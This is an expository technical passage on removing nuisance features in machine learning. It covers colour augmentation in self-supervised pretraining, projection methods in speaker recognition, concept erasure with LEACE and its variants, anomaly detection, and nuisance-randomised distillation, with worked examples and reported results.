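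That remedy, called projection, shifts colours towards grey along the axis from green to magenta. With $a = (-1, 2, -1)$ for red, green and blue, a pixel $p$ becomes

$$p' = p - \frac{a\cdot p}{a\cdot a}\,a.$$

This sets green to the average of red and blue, but keeps the difference between red and blue and the sum of all three. A greenish fringe pixel of (100, 160, 100) becomes (120, 120, 120), and a magenta one of (160, 100, 160) becomes (140, 140, 140), so both turn grey. But it also turns a green leaf of (60, 120, 40) a dull brown, (83, 73, 63).

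The other remedy, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. Fringes come from a displacement between channels, so a single channel can't show them.

The two remedies gave similar results when Doersch and colleagues fine-tuned the network to detect objects in Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs. Mean average precision was 45.7 with projection and 46.3 with colour dropping. The same kind of network without pretraining scored 39.8, and an earlier detector pretrained on ImageNet labels scored 54.2. The comparison doesn't include a network pretrained with the fringes left in, so it doesn't show how much the remedies contributed.

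*Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler remedy that separates colour from brightness and blurs only the colour. This blurs away the thin fringes, while larger areas keep roughly their original colour. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Piotr Bojanowski and Armand Joulin found in 2017 that their self-supervised network put too much emphasis on colour, so they removed colour altogether by replacing the network's input with the output of an edge filter.

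### Two crops of one photograph share their colours

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, used a different kind of puzzle, called contrastive learning. Their method, SimCLR, cuts two random crops from every photograph in a batch and trains the network to match crops from the same photograph. In a batch of 4,096 photographs, each crop has one partner and 8,190 others to reject. For partners $i$ and $j$ the loss is

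$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $z$ stands for the features of a crop, sim measures how similar two sets of features are, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when a crop resembles its partner much more than it resembles the rest.

Two crops of a beach photograph usually share the same blues and yellows, even if one shows a boat and the other a parasol. Chen and colleagues found that histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity, are enough to tell photographs apart. They suspected that networks match crops this way instead of learning what the crops show.

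Their remedy is to distort the colours of each crop separately. The program randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue with probability 0.8, then converts the crop to greyscale with probability 0.2. In 32% of pairs exactly one crop is grey, so comparing their colours is useless.

To judge the features, Chen and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In their test of simple combinations, cropping with colour distortion gave 56.3% accuracy and colour distortion alone gave 18.8%. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites these figures. Colour distortion alone probably does worse because both views then show the same part of the image, so the network can match them by the position of edges.

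*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) reports results for the opposite case, cropping without colour distortion. It compares SimCLR with a new method, BYOL, which trains one network to predict another network's features for a second view of the same photograph, without contrasting it with other photographs.

| Augmentation | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Without blur | 65.2% | 71.2% |
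| Without colour jitter | 63.7% | 71.8% |
| Without greyscale | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Without colour jitter or greyscale | 45.7% | 63.4% |

Without any colour distortion, SimCLR lost 22 points and BYOL lost only nine. A plausible reason is that SimCLR's training task is to pick one photograph out of thousands, and a colour histogram helps most with that kind of task. Either half of the distortion was enough to prevent most of SimCLR's loss.

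Training with labels doesn't need this protection. When Chen and colleagues raised the colour jitter from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Their published code applies the same greyscale step at every jitter strength, which may be why weak jitter lowered SimCLR's accuracy so little.

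### Flowers, birds and a separate space for colour

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that a network trained to ignore colour will do badly on tasks that depend on it, such as telling red cars from yellow ones or identifying species of birds and flowers. Their most direct evidence concerns rotation. They added random rotations to MoCo, another contrastive method, and then trained a linear classifier to predict which way up an image was. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

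Their remedy, leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), gives a shared network several outputs, each with its own feature space. One space ignores every augmentation, and each of the others stays sensitive to one of them. For example, three views of a red car might include two shifted equally towards orange and one shifted towards purple. In the invariant space, all three should have the same features. In the colour space, only the two orange views should match, and the purple view is a negative example in the denominator of the loss. The shared network can do well in both spaces only if it keeps information about colour. Later users can take either the shared network's features or, in a version called LooC++, the features of all the spaces joined together.

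The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers on these features. The flower classifiers had ten training examples per class.

| Method | 1,010 species (iNaturalist) | 200 birds | 102 flowers | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo with colour distortion | 36.2% | 36.7% | 77.3% | 81.0% |
| LooC with colour and rotation | 44.0% | 39.6% | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| LooC++ with colour and rotation | 46.1% | 39.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

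Much of the ten-point gain on iNaturalist doesn't come from separating the spaces. In another comparison, Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo several outputs and the same augmentations as LooC++, which now included random textures. MoCo then scored 43.4% on iNaturalist and 80.5% on flowers, compared with 45.9% and 81.9% for LooC++.

Adding only the colour space to LooC++'s invariant space raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9% on iNaturalist and from 77.6% to 79.5% on flowers. But adding the texture space instead gave 43.0% and 80.5%, so some of the gain may come from having more features. None of the comparisons includes MoCo without colour distortion, which would have measured the harm directly. The claim that colour invariance hurts accuracy on flowers and birds is plausible, but these figures support it only indirectly.

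Some of the lost information may also survive in the layers that people reuse. SimCLR computes its loss after a small extra network, the projection head, which users later discard. Chen and colleagues could predict an image's rotation with 67.6% accuracy from the features before the head, but only 25.6% after it, about chance. They could predict whether an image was in colour or grey with 99.3% accuracy before the head and 97.4% after it, though this test doesn't show whether the features distinguish one hue from another.

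Fine-tuning can make up for poor features if there are enough labels. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, a linear classifier on SimCLR's frozen features scored 37.4%, compared with 53.7% for a network pretrained on labels. After fine-tuning, the two networks scored 75.9% and 75.8%. Both were pretrained with colour distortion, so the initial gap doesn't show how much the distortion reduced accuracy.

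*Planckian Jitter* (2022) changes the augmentation so that colours vary only as they would under a different light source. The network therefore learns to ignore the lighting but not the object's own colour. The paper reports better results on tasks where the object's colour matters, and larger gains from combining these features with ones that emphasise shape. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies separate spaces to music recordings.

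### Which task decides what is a nuisance

The information lost by removing a feature, $I(Y;C\mid S)$, depends on the label $Y$. During pretraining, $Y$ hasn't been chosen yet, and the model may later be used to predict hundreds of different labels. For example, if two equally common species of flower differ only in colour, colour doesn't help tell whether a photograph shows a flower, but it provides one bit of information about the species, and a network that ignores it can only guess between the two. Whether colour is a nuisance therefore depends on the task, and whoever pretrains a reusable model has to choose the augmentations without knowing the task.

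Whether to ignore colour can depend on the task, even when the images are the same. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applies SimCLR to images of the northern lights. Colour distortion somewhat improved classification but made the features worse for clustering and other uses, so the researchers left it out.

The same conflict arises in robotics. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) uses a spotlight to disrupt models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Where colour didn't matter, both indiscriminate colour augmentation and the paper's defence, ChromaGuard, worked. Success under the spotlight rose from 0% to 67.5% for one model and from 25.0% to 77.5% for another. When the instruction depended on colour, the indiscriminately augmented model did poorly and ChromaGuard did much better. One of the models, π0.5,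 often grasped an object of the wrong colour even in normal light, which the paper tentatively attributes to the model's pretraining. *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) raises the same objection to invariance in general, citing Xiao and colleagues.

### Larger datasets and current models

With enough data, colour distortion matters much less than it did for SimCLR. Moutakanni and colleagues retrained DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised model from Meta, keeping the random crop and resize augmentations but removing blur, flips and every change to colour and brightness. With 142 million training images, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.5%. With the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the model trained without the removed augmentations reached 78.7%, while the one trained with them was well above 80%. The 78.7% result also required careful tuning. With training settings meant for larger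 datasets, removing the augmentations lowered accuracy by 29 points, about as much as SimCLR had lost in an earlier study.

Moutakanni and colleagues also tried applying identical colour changes to all crops of a photograph, which varies the data but gives the network no reason to ignore colour. Accuracy was 1.3 points below normal with the small dataset and 0.4 points below with the largest, so they conclude that augmentation helps mainly by supplying more varied data.

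They describe invariance as harmful on most of the new domains and tasks they tried, but little of this evidence is about colour. Four of the six datasets from new domains are chest X-rays, which are grey. On traffic signs, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.1% when they removed random resizing along with the other changes, but fell to 76.3% when they removed only the other changes. The clearest sign of a benefit from colour comes from a collection of retail products, where all three reduced versions gained 0.8 to 1.6 points.

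Small contrastive models can still learn to rely on colour. In *Stable Single-Pixel Contrastive Learning for Semantic and Geometric Tasks* (2025), some runs on Colored MNIST encoded colour, with about 85% accuracy in-distribution and 10% out-of-distribution, while others suppressed it, with about 75% in both settings. When the loss compared only points within an image, the features ignored colour. Giving more weight to comparisons between images made the features encode colour more often, presumably because colour helps to tell images apart.

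In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared how finely about 50 pretrained models and humans distinguish colours. Around each reference colour they sampled 500 others, half of them too close to the reference for people to tell apart from it, and measured how much that half overlapped with the 250 colours a model placed closest. Self-supervised models generally did best, but the highest overlap was about 0.22, and by the paper's description a random choice of 250 colours should score about 0.33 (125 in common out of 375). Until someone explains this discrepancy, the ranking is only weak evidence that colour distortion had not made the self-supervised models colour-blind.

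Ten years after the work on lens fringes, pretrained models still pick up traces of the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained models. Even with 95% of each photograph masked, a linear classifier on the features could predict the camera's manufacturer well above chance. Models trained to match images with captions kept the strongest traces. In one CLIP model, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% in DINOv2. Self-supervised models generally kept the least information about processing such as JPEG compression. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the caption-trained models are so sensitive because their pretraining lacks strong augmentation. If so, the versions of DINOv2 trained without colour changes may depend more on the camera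 than the original does, which wouldn't show up in their ImageNet accuracy.

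## Removing a nuisance from a network's internal features

A telephone alters a caller's voice throughout a recording, so deleting part of the sound cannot remove its effect. The topic of a text is just as hard to remove, because the words that reveal it also carry the rest of the meaning. In such cases, a designer can instead remove the nuisance from the features the model computes. Adversarial penalties also act on internal features, but they require training the network, whereas the methods below can edit the features of a network that is already trained.

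### Projecting out a direction

Suppose a model represents each recording by two numbers. Anna's recording is (2, 1) on a landline and (5, 5) on a mobile, and Ben's is (3, −1) on a landline and (6, 3) on a mobile. Switching from landline to mobile adds (3, 4) for both speakers. Anna's landline recording is 5 units from her own mobile recording but only about 2.2 from Ben's landline recording. A system that matched recordings by distance would confuse the two speakers.

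The remedy is to find the directions in which features move when only the nuisance changes, and subtract whatever lies along them, as Doersch and colleagues did with the green–magenta axis of pixel colours:

$$h' = h - VV^\top h.$$

Here $h$ is the list of features, and the columns of $V$ are the nuisance directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The product $V^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along each direction.

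In the example, $V$ has one column, (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1. Anna's landline recording extends $0.6\times2 + 0.8\times1 = 2$ units along it, and subtracting $2\times(0.6, 0.8)$ leaves (0.8, −0.6). Her mobile recording extends 7 units along it, and subtracting $7\times(0.6, 0.8)$ also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both of Ben's recordings become (2.4, −1.8). Each speaker's features are now the same on either telephone, and the two speakers are 2 units apart.

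They were 2.2 units apart on the landline because their voices also differed slightly along the direction that the projection removed. The projection removes everything in that direction, whatever caused it.

### Speaker recognition

Speaker-recognition researchers adopted this method around 2005 under the name nuisance attribute projection (NAP). As Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007), in *NAP and WCCN*, explain, it starts from a within-speaker covariance matrix, which summarises how recordings of the same person differ:

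$$S = \frac1N \sum_{s,i} (h_{s,i} - \bar h_s)(h_{s,i} - \bar h_s)^\top,$$

where $h_{s,i}$ is recording $i$ of speaker $s$, $\bar h_s$ is that speaker's average and $N$ is the number of recordings. The columns of $V$ are the leading eigenvectors of $S$, the directions in which one person's recordings vary most. For Anna and Ben, the leading eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8) and there is no variation at right angles to it. The designer needs to know who is speaking in each training recording but not which telephone they used.

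The features at that time came from statistical models of speech, and a support vector machine (SVM) classified them. An SVM compares two recordings through a kernel, which in this case is the inner product of their feature vectors. Projecting both feature vectors changes the kernel to $h_1^\top(I - VV^\top)h_2$, so the designer can build NAP into it. McLaren, Vogt and colleagues used NAP in this form in *A comparison of session variability compensation techniques for SVM-based speaker recognition* (2007) and found that, on two standard test collections, it reduced the effects of differences between recording sessions.

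NAP treats everything that varies within a speaker as a nuisance, including the effects of mood or a cold. That suits a system that identifies people, but the same projection could remove the information an emotion detector needs. *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification* (Karam and Campbell, 2009) contrasts NAP with an approach that makes the classifier rely on directions in which speakers differ. The same direction can vary both within a speaker and between speakers. In the example, Anna and Ben differ a little along the telephone's direction.

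### What LEACE guarantees

For some nuisances, the designer has labels, such as the gender of the person a biography describes, but no pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. Removing a labelled property from features is called concept erasure. One method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the label, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats. This can remove many dimensions. When researchers used INLP to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the features of the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

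In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) did the same job by removing 17 dimensions. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average features. The "if" direction has a short proof. For any convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average features. If all classes share the same average, the classifier makes the same prediction at every class's average, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

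Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the features least, in mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and $\mu$ is the average of all features.

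The rescaling matters when features are correlated. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first differs on average between men and women. Plain projection sets the first feature to zero, which is a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second feature, which is 0.8 times the second feature's value. This reduces the mean squared change to 0.36. The prediction contains no linear information about gender because the second feature has none.

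To test LEACE, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's features for short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the edited features, accuracy was 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158, so erasing gender with LEACE did not ensure equal treatment.

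### A non-linear reader may still recover the concept

Equal group averages can hide a concept from linear classifiers without removing it. For example, if a feature is 0 for every woman and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for each man, both groups average 0, but squaring the feature reveals gender because the result is 0 for women and 1 for men.

Large pretrained models leave plenty of such information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase one labelled attribute at a time from the features that four image models produced for the CelebA photographs. It then measured how well classifiers could recover the attribute, using AUC, the ranking score used earlier for tissue slides, where guessing gives 0.5.

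| Classifier trained on the erased features | AUC for the erased attribute |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row is exact because LEACE guarantees it. The second row shows that the guarantee holds only approximately on new data. The third row matters most when the edited features go into further network layers, since those layers can do what the small network did. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the features, unless the designer knows in detail how the data were generated.

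The LEACE paper also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer of a deep network in turn, refitting each time because an edit at one layer changes the features at the next. Using it to remove part of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Part of speech helps predict text, so some increase was inevitable, but its size depended heavily on how cleanly the eraser worked.

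### Projection during training

Belrose and colleagues suggested that erasure could also become part of pretraining or fine-tuning. One such method, concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), ablates unwanted directions while a language model is being fine-tuned.

If a fixed projection is applied during training and later layers receive only $h'$, the gradient that reaches $h$ is $(I - VV^\top)g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$. This gradient has no component along the deleted directions, so the model cannot lower its training loss by using them at that layer. A projection added only after training removes information that the model may already depend on.

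However, a network trained under such a constraint may still learn to use the unwanted concept. It might encode the concept non-linearly, a possibility that Belrose and colleagues left open in 2023, or use directions that the designer failed to include in $V$. A low training loss cannot rule out either possibility, so the designer needs test data in which the concept is no longer correlated with the right answer.

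### Altering the lighting on purpose

Labels are unnecessary when the designer can imitate the nuisance. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to factory inspection, where a system has to flag defects after learning only from images of sound parts. A frozen DINOv3 model, the teacher, computes 768 features for each small patch of the image, at four depths. A student network learns to predict these features on sound parts. It predicts poorly at a crack, so the difference between teacher and student, the residual $r$, is large. A new lamp can also make the residual large, which causes the system to flag a sound part.

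To find the feature directions that respond to lighting and background, NFAD (nuisance-filtered anomaly detection) makes altered copies of each training image. It changes the brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading in some copies, and replaces the background with a plain colour or noise in others. Subtracting the original's features from the copy's cancels the features of the photographed part and leaves the response to the alteration. NFAD keeps the 16 directions that respond most to lighting and the 16 that respond most to background, and projects these 32 directions out of the residual.

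The main test used photographs of aero-engine blades with real changes in lighting, background and viewpoint. Projection raised the AUC for detecting defective blades from 0.867 to 0.910, while the best of eight other methods scored 0.846. NFAD's lowest AUC was 0.860, on new viewpoints, which its alterations don't imitate.

The deliberate alterations contributed less than one might expect. When Cao and colleagues instead chose $V$ from the directions in which features varied most within ordinary images, the AUC was already 0.905. On a second dataset with artificial corruptions, projection raised the AUC by 0.045 under strong noise, even though NFAD had not used noise to find $V$. The gain was only 0.014 under strong brightness changes, which NFAD had used. Perhaps the method mostly removes directions that are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance.

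The benefit also depends on the detector. Projection raised the AUC of RD4AD, an older teacher–student detector, from 0.811 to as much as 0.828. But removing 64 directions per family lowered the AUC of UniAD, which learns all object types in one model, from 0.560 to 0.519.

### Why detection and localisation need different projections

The nuisance directions in NFAD contain much of the evidence of defects. On the blades, the 32 nuisance directions held 42% of the residual's squared length, for both defective and sound patches. Random directions would hold about 4%. For the difference between the average defective patch and the average sound one, the share was 58%. A designer therefore cannot tell from direction alone whether part of a residual comes from a lamp or a crack.

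Full projection nevertheless helps detection, which gives each image one score and compares scores between images. Before projection, the typical residual on sound patches was 23% larger with a new background than in the original setting; afterwards, it was 10% larger. Within each setting, projection shrank the residuals on defective patches by about as much as those on sound patches, so defects still stood out. With a new background, the ratio of defective to sound residuals rose from 1.85 to 1.95.

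Localisation has to show where the defect is, so losing evidence at the defect itself does more harm. A change of lamp usually affects the whole image, whereas a crack affects a few patches. NFAD therefore measures, on unaltered images of sound parts, how far each direction varies for whole images together:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the image averages}}{\text{variance over all patches}}.$$

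A value near 1 means that the feature changes uniformly across the whole image, and a value near 0 means that it varies from patch to patch. For localisation, NFAD does not remove the quarter of directions with the lowest values.

It also removes less when the residual is already concentrated in a few places. If $e_p$ is the size of the response at patch $p$ and $P$ is the number of patches, it computes

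$$\phi = \frac{\big(\sum_p e_p\big)^2}{P\sum_p e_p^2}.$$

If an image's four patches have responses of 1, 1, 1 and 1, $\phi$ is 1. If the responses are 4, 0, 0 and 0, $\phi$ is 0.25. NFAD divides $\phi$ by its median on the training images, caps the result at 1 and multiplies the projection by this capped value. If the median were 0.5, the image with even responses would get the full projection, and the image with the concentrated response would get half of it.

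Sparing directions in this way brought only a small gain on the blades. The AUC for individual pixels rose from 0.944 with full projection to 0.949, while AUPRO, a score for how well the map covers each defective region, stayed at 0.906. On MVTec AD, a standard collection without such shifts, AUPRO fell from 0.925 to 0.921.

The conflict is clearer when the number of directions changes. Increasing the total from 16 to 64 raised the detection score from 0.898 to 0.914 but lowered AUPRO from 0.911 to 0.900.

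### When the data tie nuisance and signal together

NFAD compares two versions of the same image, so its directions cannot reflect a correlation between lamps and defects in the training set. LEACE compares groups of different examples, so any correlation between the concept and the label affects which direction it removes.

He and colleagues show the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which is visible on the X-ray, and classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The researchers erased the tube from the features of RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, to protect patients' treatment history, but a designer might do the same to prevent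 the shortcut.

Suppose pneumothorax raises a linear classifier's score by 1, with or without a tube, and a healthy patient scores $m_1$ with a tube and $m_0$ without. Since 88% of images with a tube and 11% of the rest show pneumothorax, the average scores for the two groups are $m_1 + 0.88$ and $m_0 + 0.11$. LEACE makes these averages equal, so $m_1 = m_0 - 0.77$. Compared with a healthy patient without a tube, a patient with pneumothorax then scores 1 higher without a tube but only 0.23 higher with one.

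The table gives the measured AUCs. TC-LEACE is the researchers' alternative.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| – cases without a tube against images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| – cases with a tube against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
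| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

As calculated, the linear classifier's performance fell most on patients with a tube. The small neural network's performance fell little, because LEACE had hidden the information about pneumothorax from linear classifiers without destroying it. Much of the information about the tube also survived, as the strongest attack tested shows (last row).

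TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) compares images with and without a tube within each diagnosis, and removes the one or two directions that these comparisons give. Differences due only to the diagnosis stay in the features. This recovered about three quarters of what the linear classifier had lost, and protected against the tube about as well as LEACE did. Fitting TC-LEACE requires tube and diagnosis labels, but applying it to new images does not. Only 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax, so one of the directions is estimated from very little data.

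He and colleagues also prove that, when concept and label are correlated, features cannot have the same average for every value of the concept, both overall and within each class, unless they lose all linear information about the label. This may explain why the gap between men and women grew again when Belrose and colleagues retrained their profession classifier. The average features of men's and women's biographies were equal overall but could still differ within a profession.

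All the X-rays came from one hospital, so the experiment measures how much erasure reduces in-distribution performance. It does not test whether a classifier with the tube information erased would do better at a hospital where most patients have not yet been treated when they are X-rayed. In a second experiment, with 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated. Its average advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

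A designer can estimate the cost of LEACE for a linear classifier before erasing anything. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the two rates of pneumothorax, here 0.77, and let $A$ be the AUC among patients with the same tube status. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and $A$ is the same in both groups, the AUC for cases with a tube against healthy patients without one becomes

$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big),$$

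where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $A = 0.886$ this gives 0.61, close to the measured 0.614. For all pairs of patients who differed in tube status, the full version of the estimate was somewhat too pessimistic, predicting that they would contribute 0.146 to the fall in AUC, compared with a measured 0.128.

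## Which features are suitable to remove

Converting images to greyscale restored the digit classifier's accuracy but did not help the CoinRun agents. Erasing the chest tube from X-ray features also removed evidence of disease. The table compares one experiment from each of the seven cases. It lists accuracies or success rates before and after the remedy, except in the last row, which gives AUC.

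| Case | Nuisance | Expected change | Did it also carry signal? | Method | With the shift | Without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | Its link to the label reverses | Only in training | Greyscale | 17.1% → 73.0% | 87.4% → 73.5% |
| CoinRun | Look of the background | New backgrounds | Little, apart from two boxes that show speed | Random layer with feature matching | 34.6% → 78.1% | 100% → 100% |
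| Tissue slides | Shade of the dyes | A new hospital | Yes, the contrast between dyes shows the nuclei | Stain jitter | 65.2% → 90.5% | 89.3% → 96.7% |
| Objects at night | Lighting | Day to night | Very little | Edge map (W) | 48.3% → 59.7% | 80.4% → 81.5% |
| Object recognition | Texture | Photographs to sketches | Yes | Adding repainted photographs | 23.7% → 30.8% | 73.9% → 72.2% |
| Pretraining without labels | Colours shared by two crops | New tasks | Depends on the task | Distorting each crop's colours separately | Not tested | 45.7% → 67.9% |
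| Factory inspection | Lamps and backgrounds | New lamps, backgrounds and viewpoints | Yes, its directions also respond to defects | Projecting internal features | 0.867 → 0.910 | No comparable figure |

The last column is more informative than the gains, which can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks and shifts differ too much. Only the digit classifier lost much accuracy without a shift, because colour predicted its training labels better than shape did. In the other cases, the nuisance feature predicted the label less well, and randomising it also gave the model more varied data.

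Four questions help to decide whether to remove a feature:

1. Will the feature, or its relation to the label, change?
2. Would changing the feature alone leave the right answer unchanged?
3. How much does the feature add to what remains?
4. Can the designer remove it cleanly?

### Will the feature change?

If the data distribution stays the same, removing a feature cannot improve an ideal model and may make it worse. The designer therefore needs a specific reason to expect a change, such as a hospital that buys its dyes from a different supplier.

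Some features remain useful even after they change. In tests from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), a model predicts the activity of one gene from the activity of ten others, and an experiment then alters one of the ten. In 39 problems, the altered gene was a cause of the target gene, and the predictors continued to work well. In the remaining problems, the altered gene correlated strongly with the target without causing it. One of the methods compared uses knowledge of whether the altered gene is a cause, keeping all ten predictors if it is and dropping the altered gene if it is not.

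### Would the right answer stay the same?

A designer can often tell whether a feature is suitable to remove by imagining a change to it and asking whether the correct output would change too. A 7 in another colour is still a 7, and restaining a tissue sample doesn't change the diagnosis. But if someone swaps the colours of the gold and silver coins in CoinRun, the agent should go to the other coin, so it needs colour information.

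Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on the model. Write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if the nuisance had the value $z$ and everything else were the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. For example, a model that judges the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

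Sometimes a feature is only partly a nuisance. Suppose the task is to predict whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, and the suspected nuisance is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't matter much. But an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful.

A feature can also pass this test and still be worth keeping, like the habitat behind a blurred animal.

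### A nuisance worth keeping

Like the colour of one card in the two-card task, a nuisance can be useless by itself but decisive alongside another feature. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $z$ be standard normal noise, independent of the label. The model receives two measurements:

$$x_1 = y + z, \qquad x_2 = z.$$

The label $y$ equals $x_1 - x_2$ exactly, but a designer might delete $x_2$ as pure noise because it gives no information about $y$ by itself. Without $x_2$, the best rule is to answer with the sign of $x_1$, which is right 84% of the time. The conditional mutual information $I(y;x_2\mid x_1)$ is about 0.51 bits out of a possible 1.

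Deleting $x_2$ also makes the model less robust. Suppose that in a new setting $z$ equals $-2y$ plus standard normal noise. Then $x_1$ equals $-y$ plus noise, and its sign matches that of $y$ only 16% of the time. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ still equals $y$, but a model without $x_2$ cannot subtract the nuisance from $x_1$.

Subtracting $x_2$ cancels $z$ well only if $x_2$ measures $z$ accurately. If $x_2$ contains $z$ plus an error of standard deviation 0.5, the sign of the difference is right 98% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, it is right only 69% of the time, which is worse than ignoring $x_2$. Subtracting only a fifth of $x_2$ would then give 87%, but the best fraction depends on how $z$ varies, which may change in a new setting.

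*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) uses cancellation to train a model that predicts the effects of actions. The method saves the state of a simulator, runs the simulator from that state once with an action and once with a reference action, and trains the model on the difference between the results. Background patterns and random noise are the same in both runs, so their contribution to the features cancels exactly if it is a fixed addition, but not if it depends on the state. In one test, the error in predicted effects was 28.4% lower than for a model trained on the same runs without comparing them. Training from scratch this way made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not.

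### Nuisance-randomised distillation

Puli and colleagues developed a training method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), that can keep useful combinations such as $x_1 - x_2$. It assumes that only the relation between nuisance and label changes between settings, so each label's frequency must stay the same, and a given label and nuisance must produce the same kinds of input everywhere. The designer needs to know the nuisance for every training example, but the finished model doesn't need it.

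The first step makes nuisance and label independent in the training data. It can do this by generating new examples or by giving each existing example the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y\mid z)}.$$

Suppose 1s and 7s are equally common and 90% of blue digits are 7s. A blue 7 gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and a blue 1 gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. After weighting, blue digits are equally likely to be 1s or 7s.

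Weighting alone is not enough. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the noise was already independent of the label, yet a model that used only $x_1$ failed in the new setting. The second step, distillation, therefore looks for features $r(x)$ that satisfy

$$y \perp z \mid r(x)$$

in the weighted data. This means that once the features are known, the nuisance gives no further information about the label. $x_1$ alone fails the condition, because anyone who knows both $x_1$ and $z$ can work out $y$. The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ satisfies it, as does the difference.

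Among the features that satisfy the condition, NuRD looks for those with the most information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that, judged by its predicted probabilities, a model using features that satisfy the condition does at least as well in every setting as one that ignores the input. They also prove that the most informative of these features perform best in every setting.

One test of NuRD used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training data, 90% of waterbirds appeared on water and 90% of landbirds on land, and the test data reversed these proportions. NuRD used only the border of each photograph as the nuisance. Standard training scored 66% and NuRD scored 83%. A model trained on birds that were equally likely to appear on either background scored 90%.

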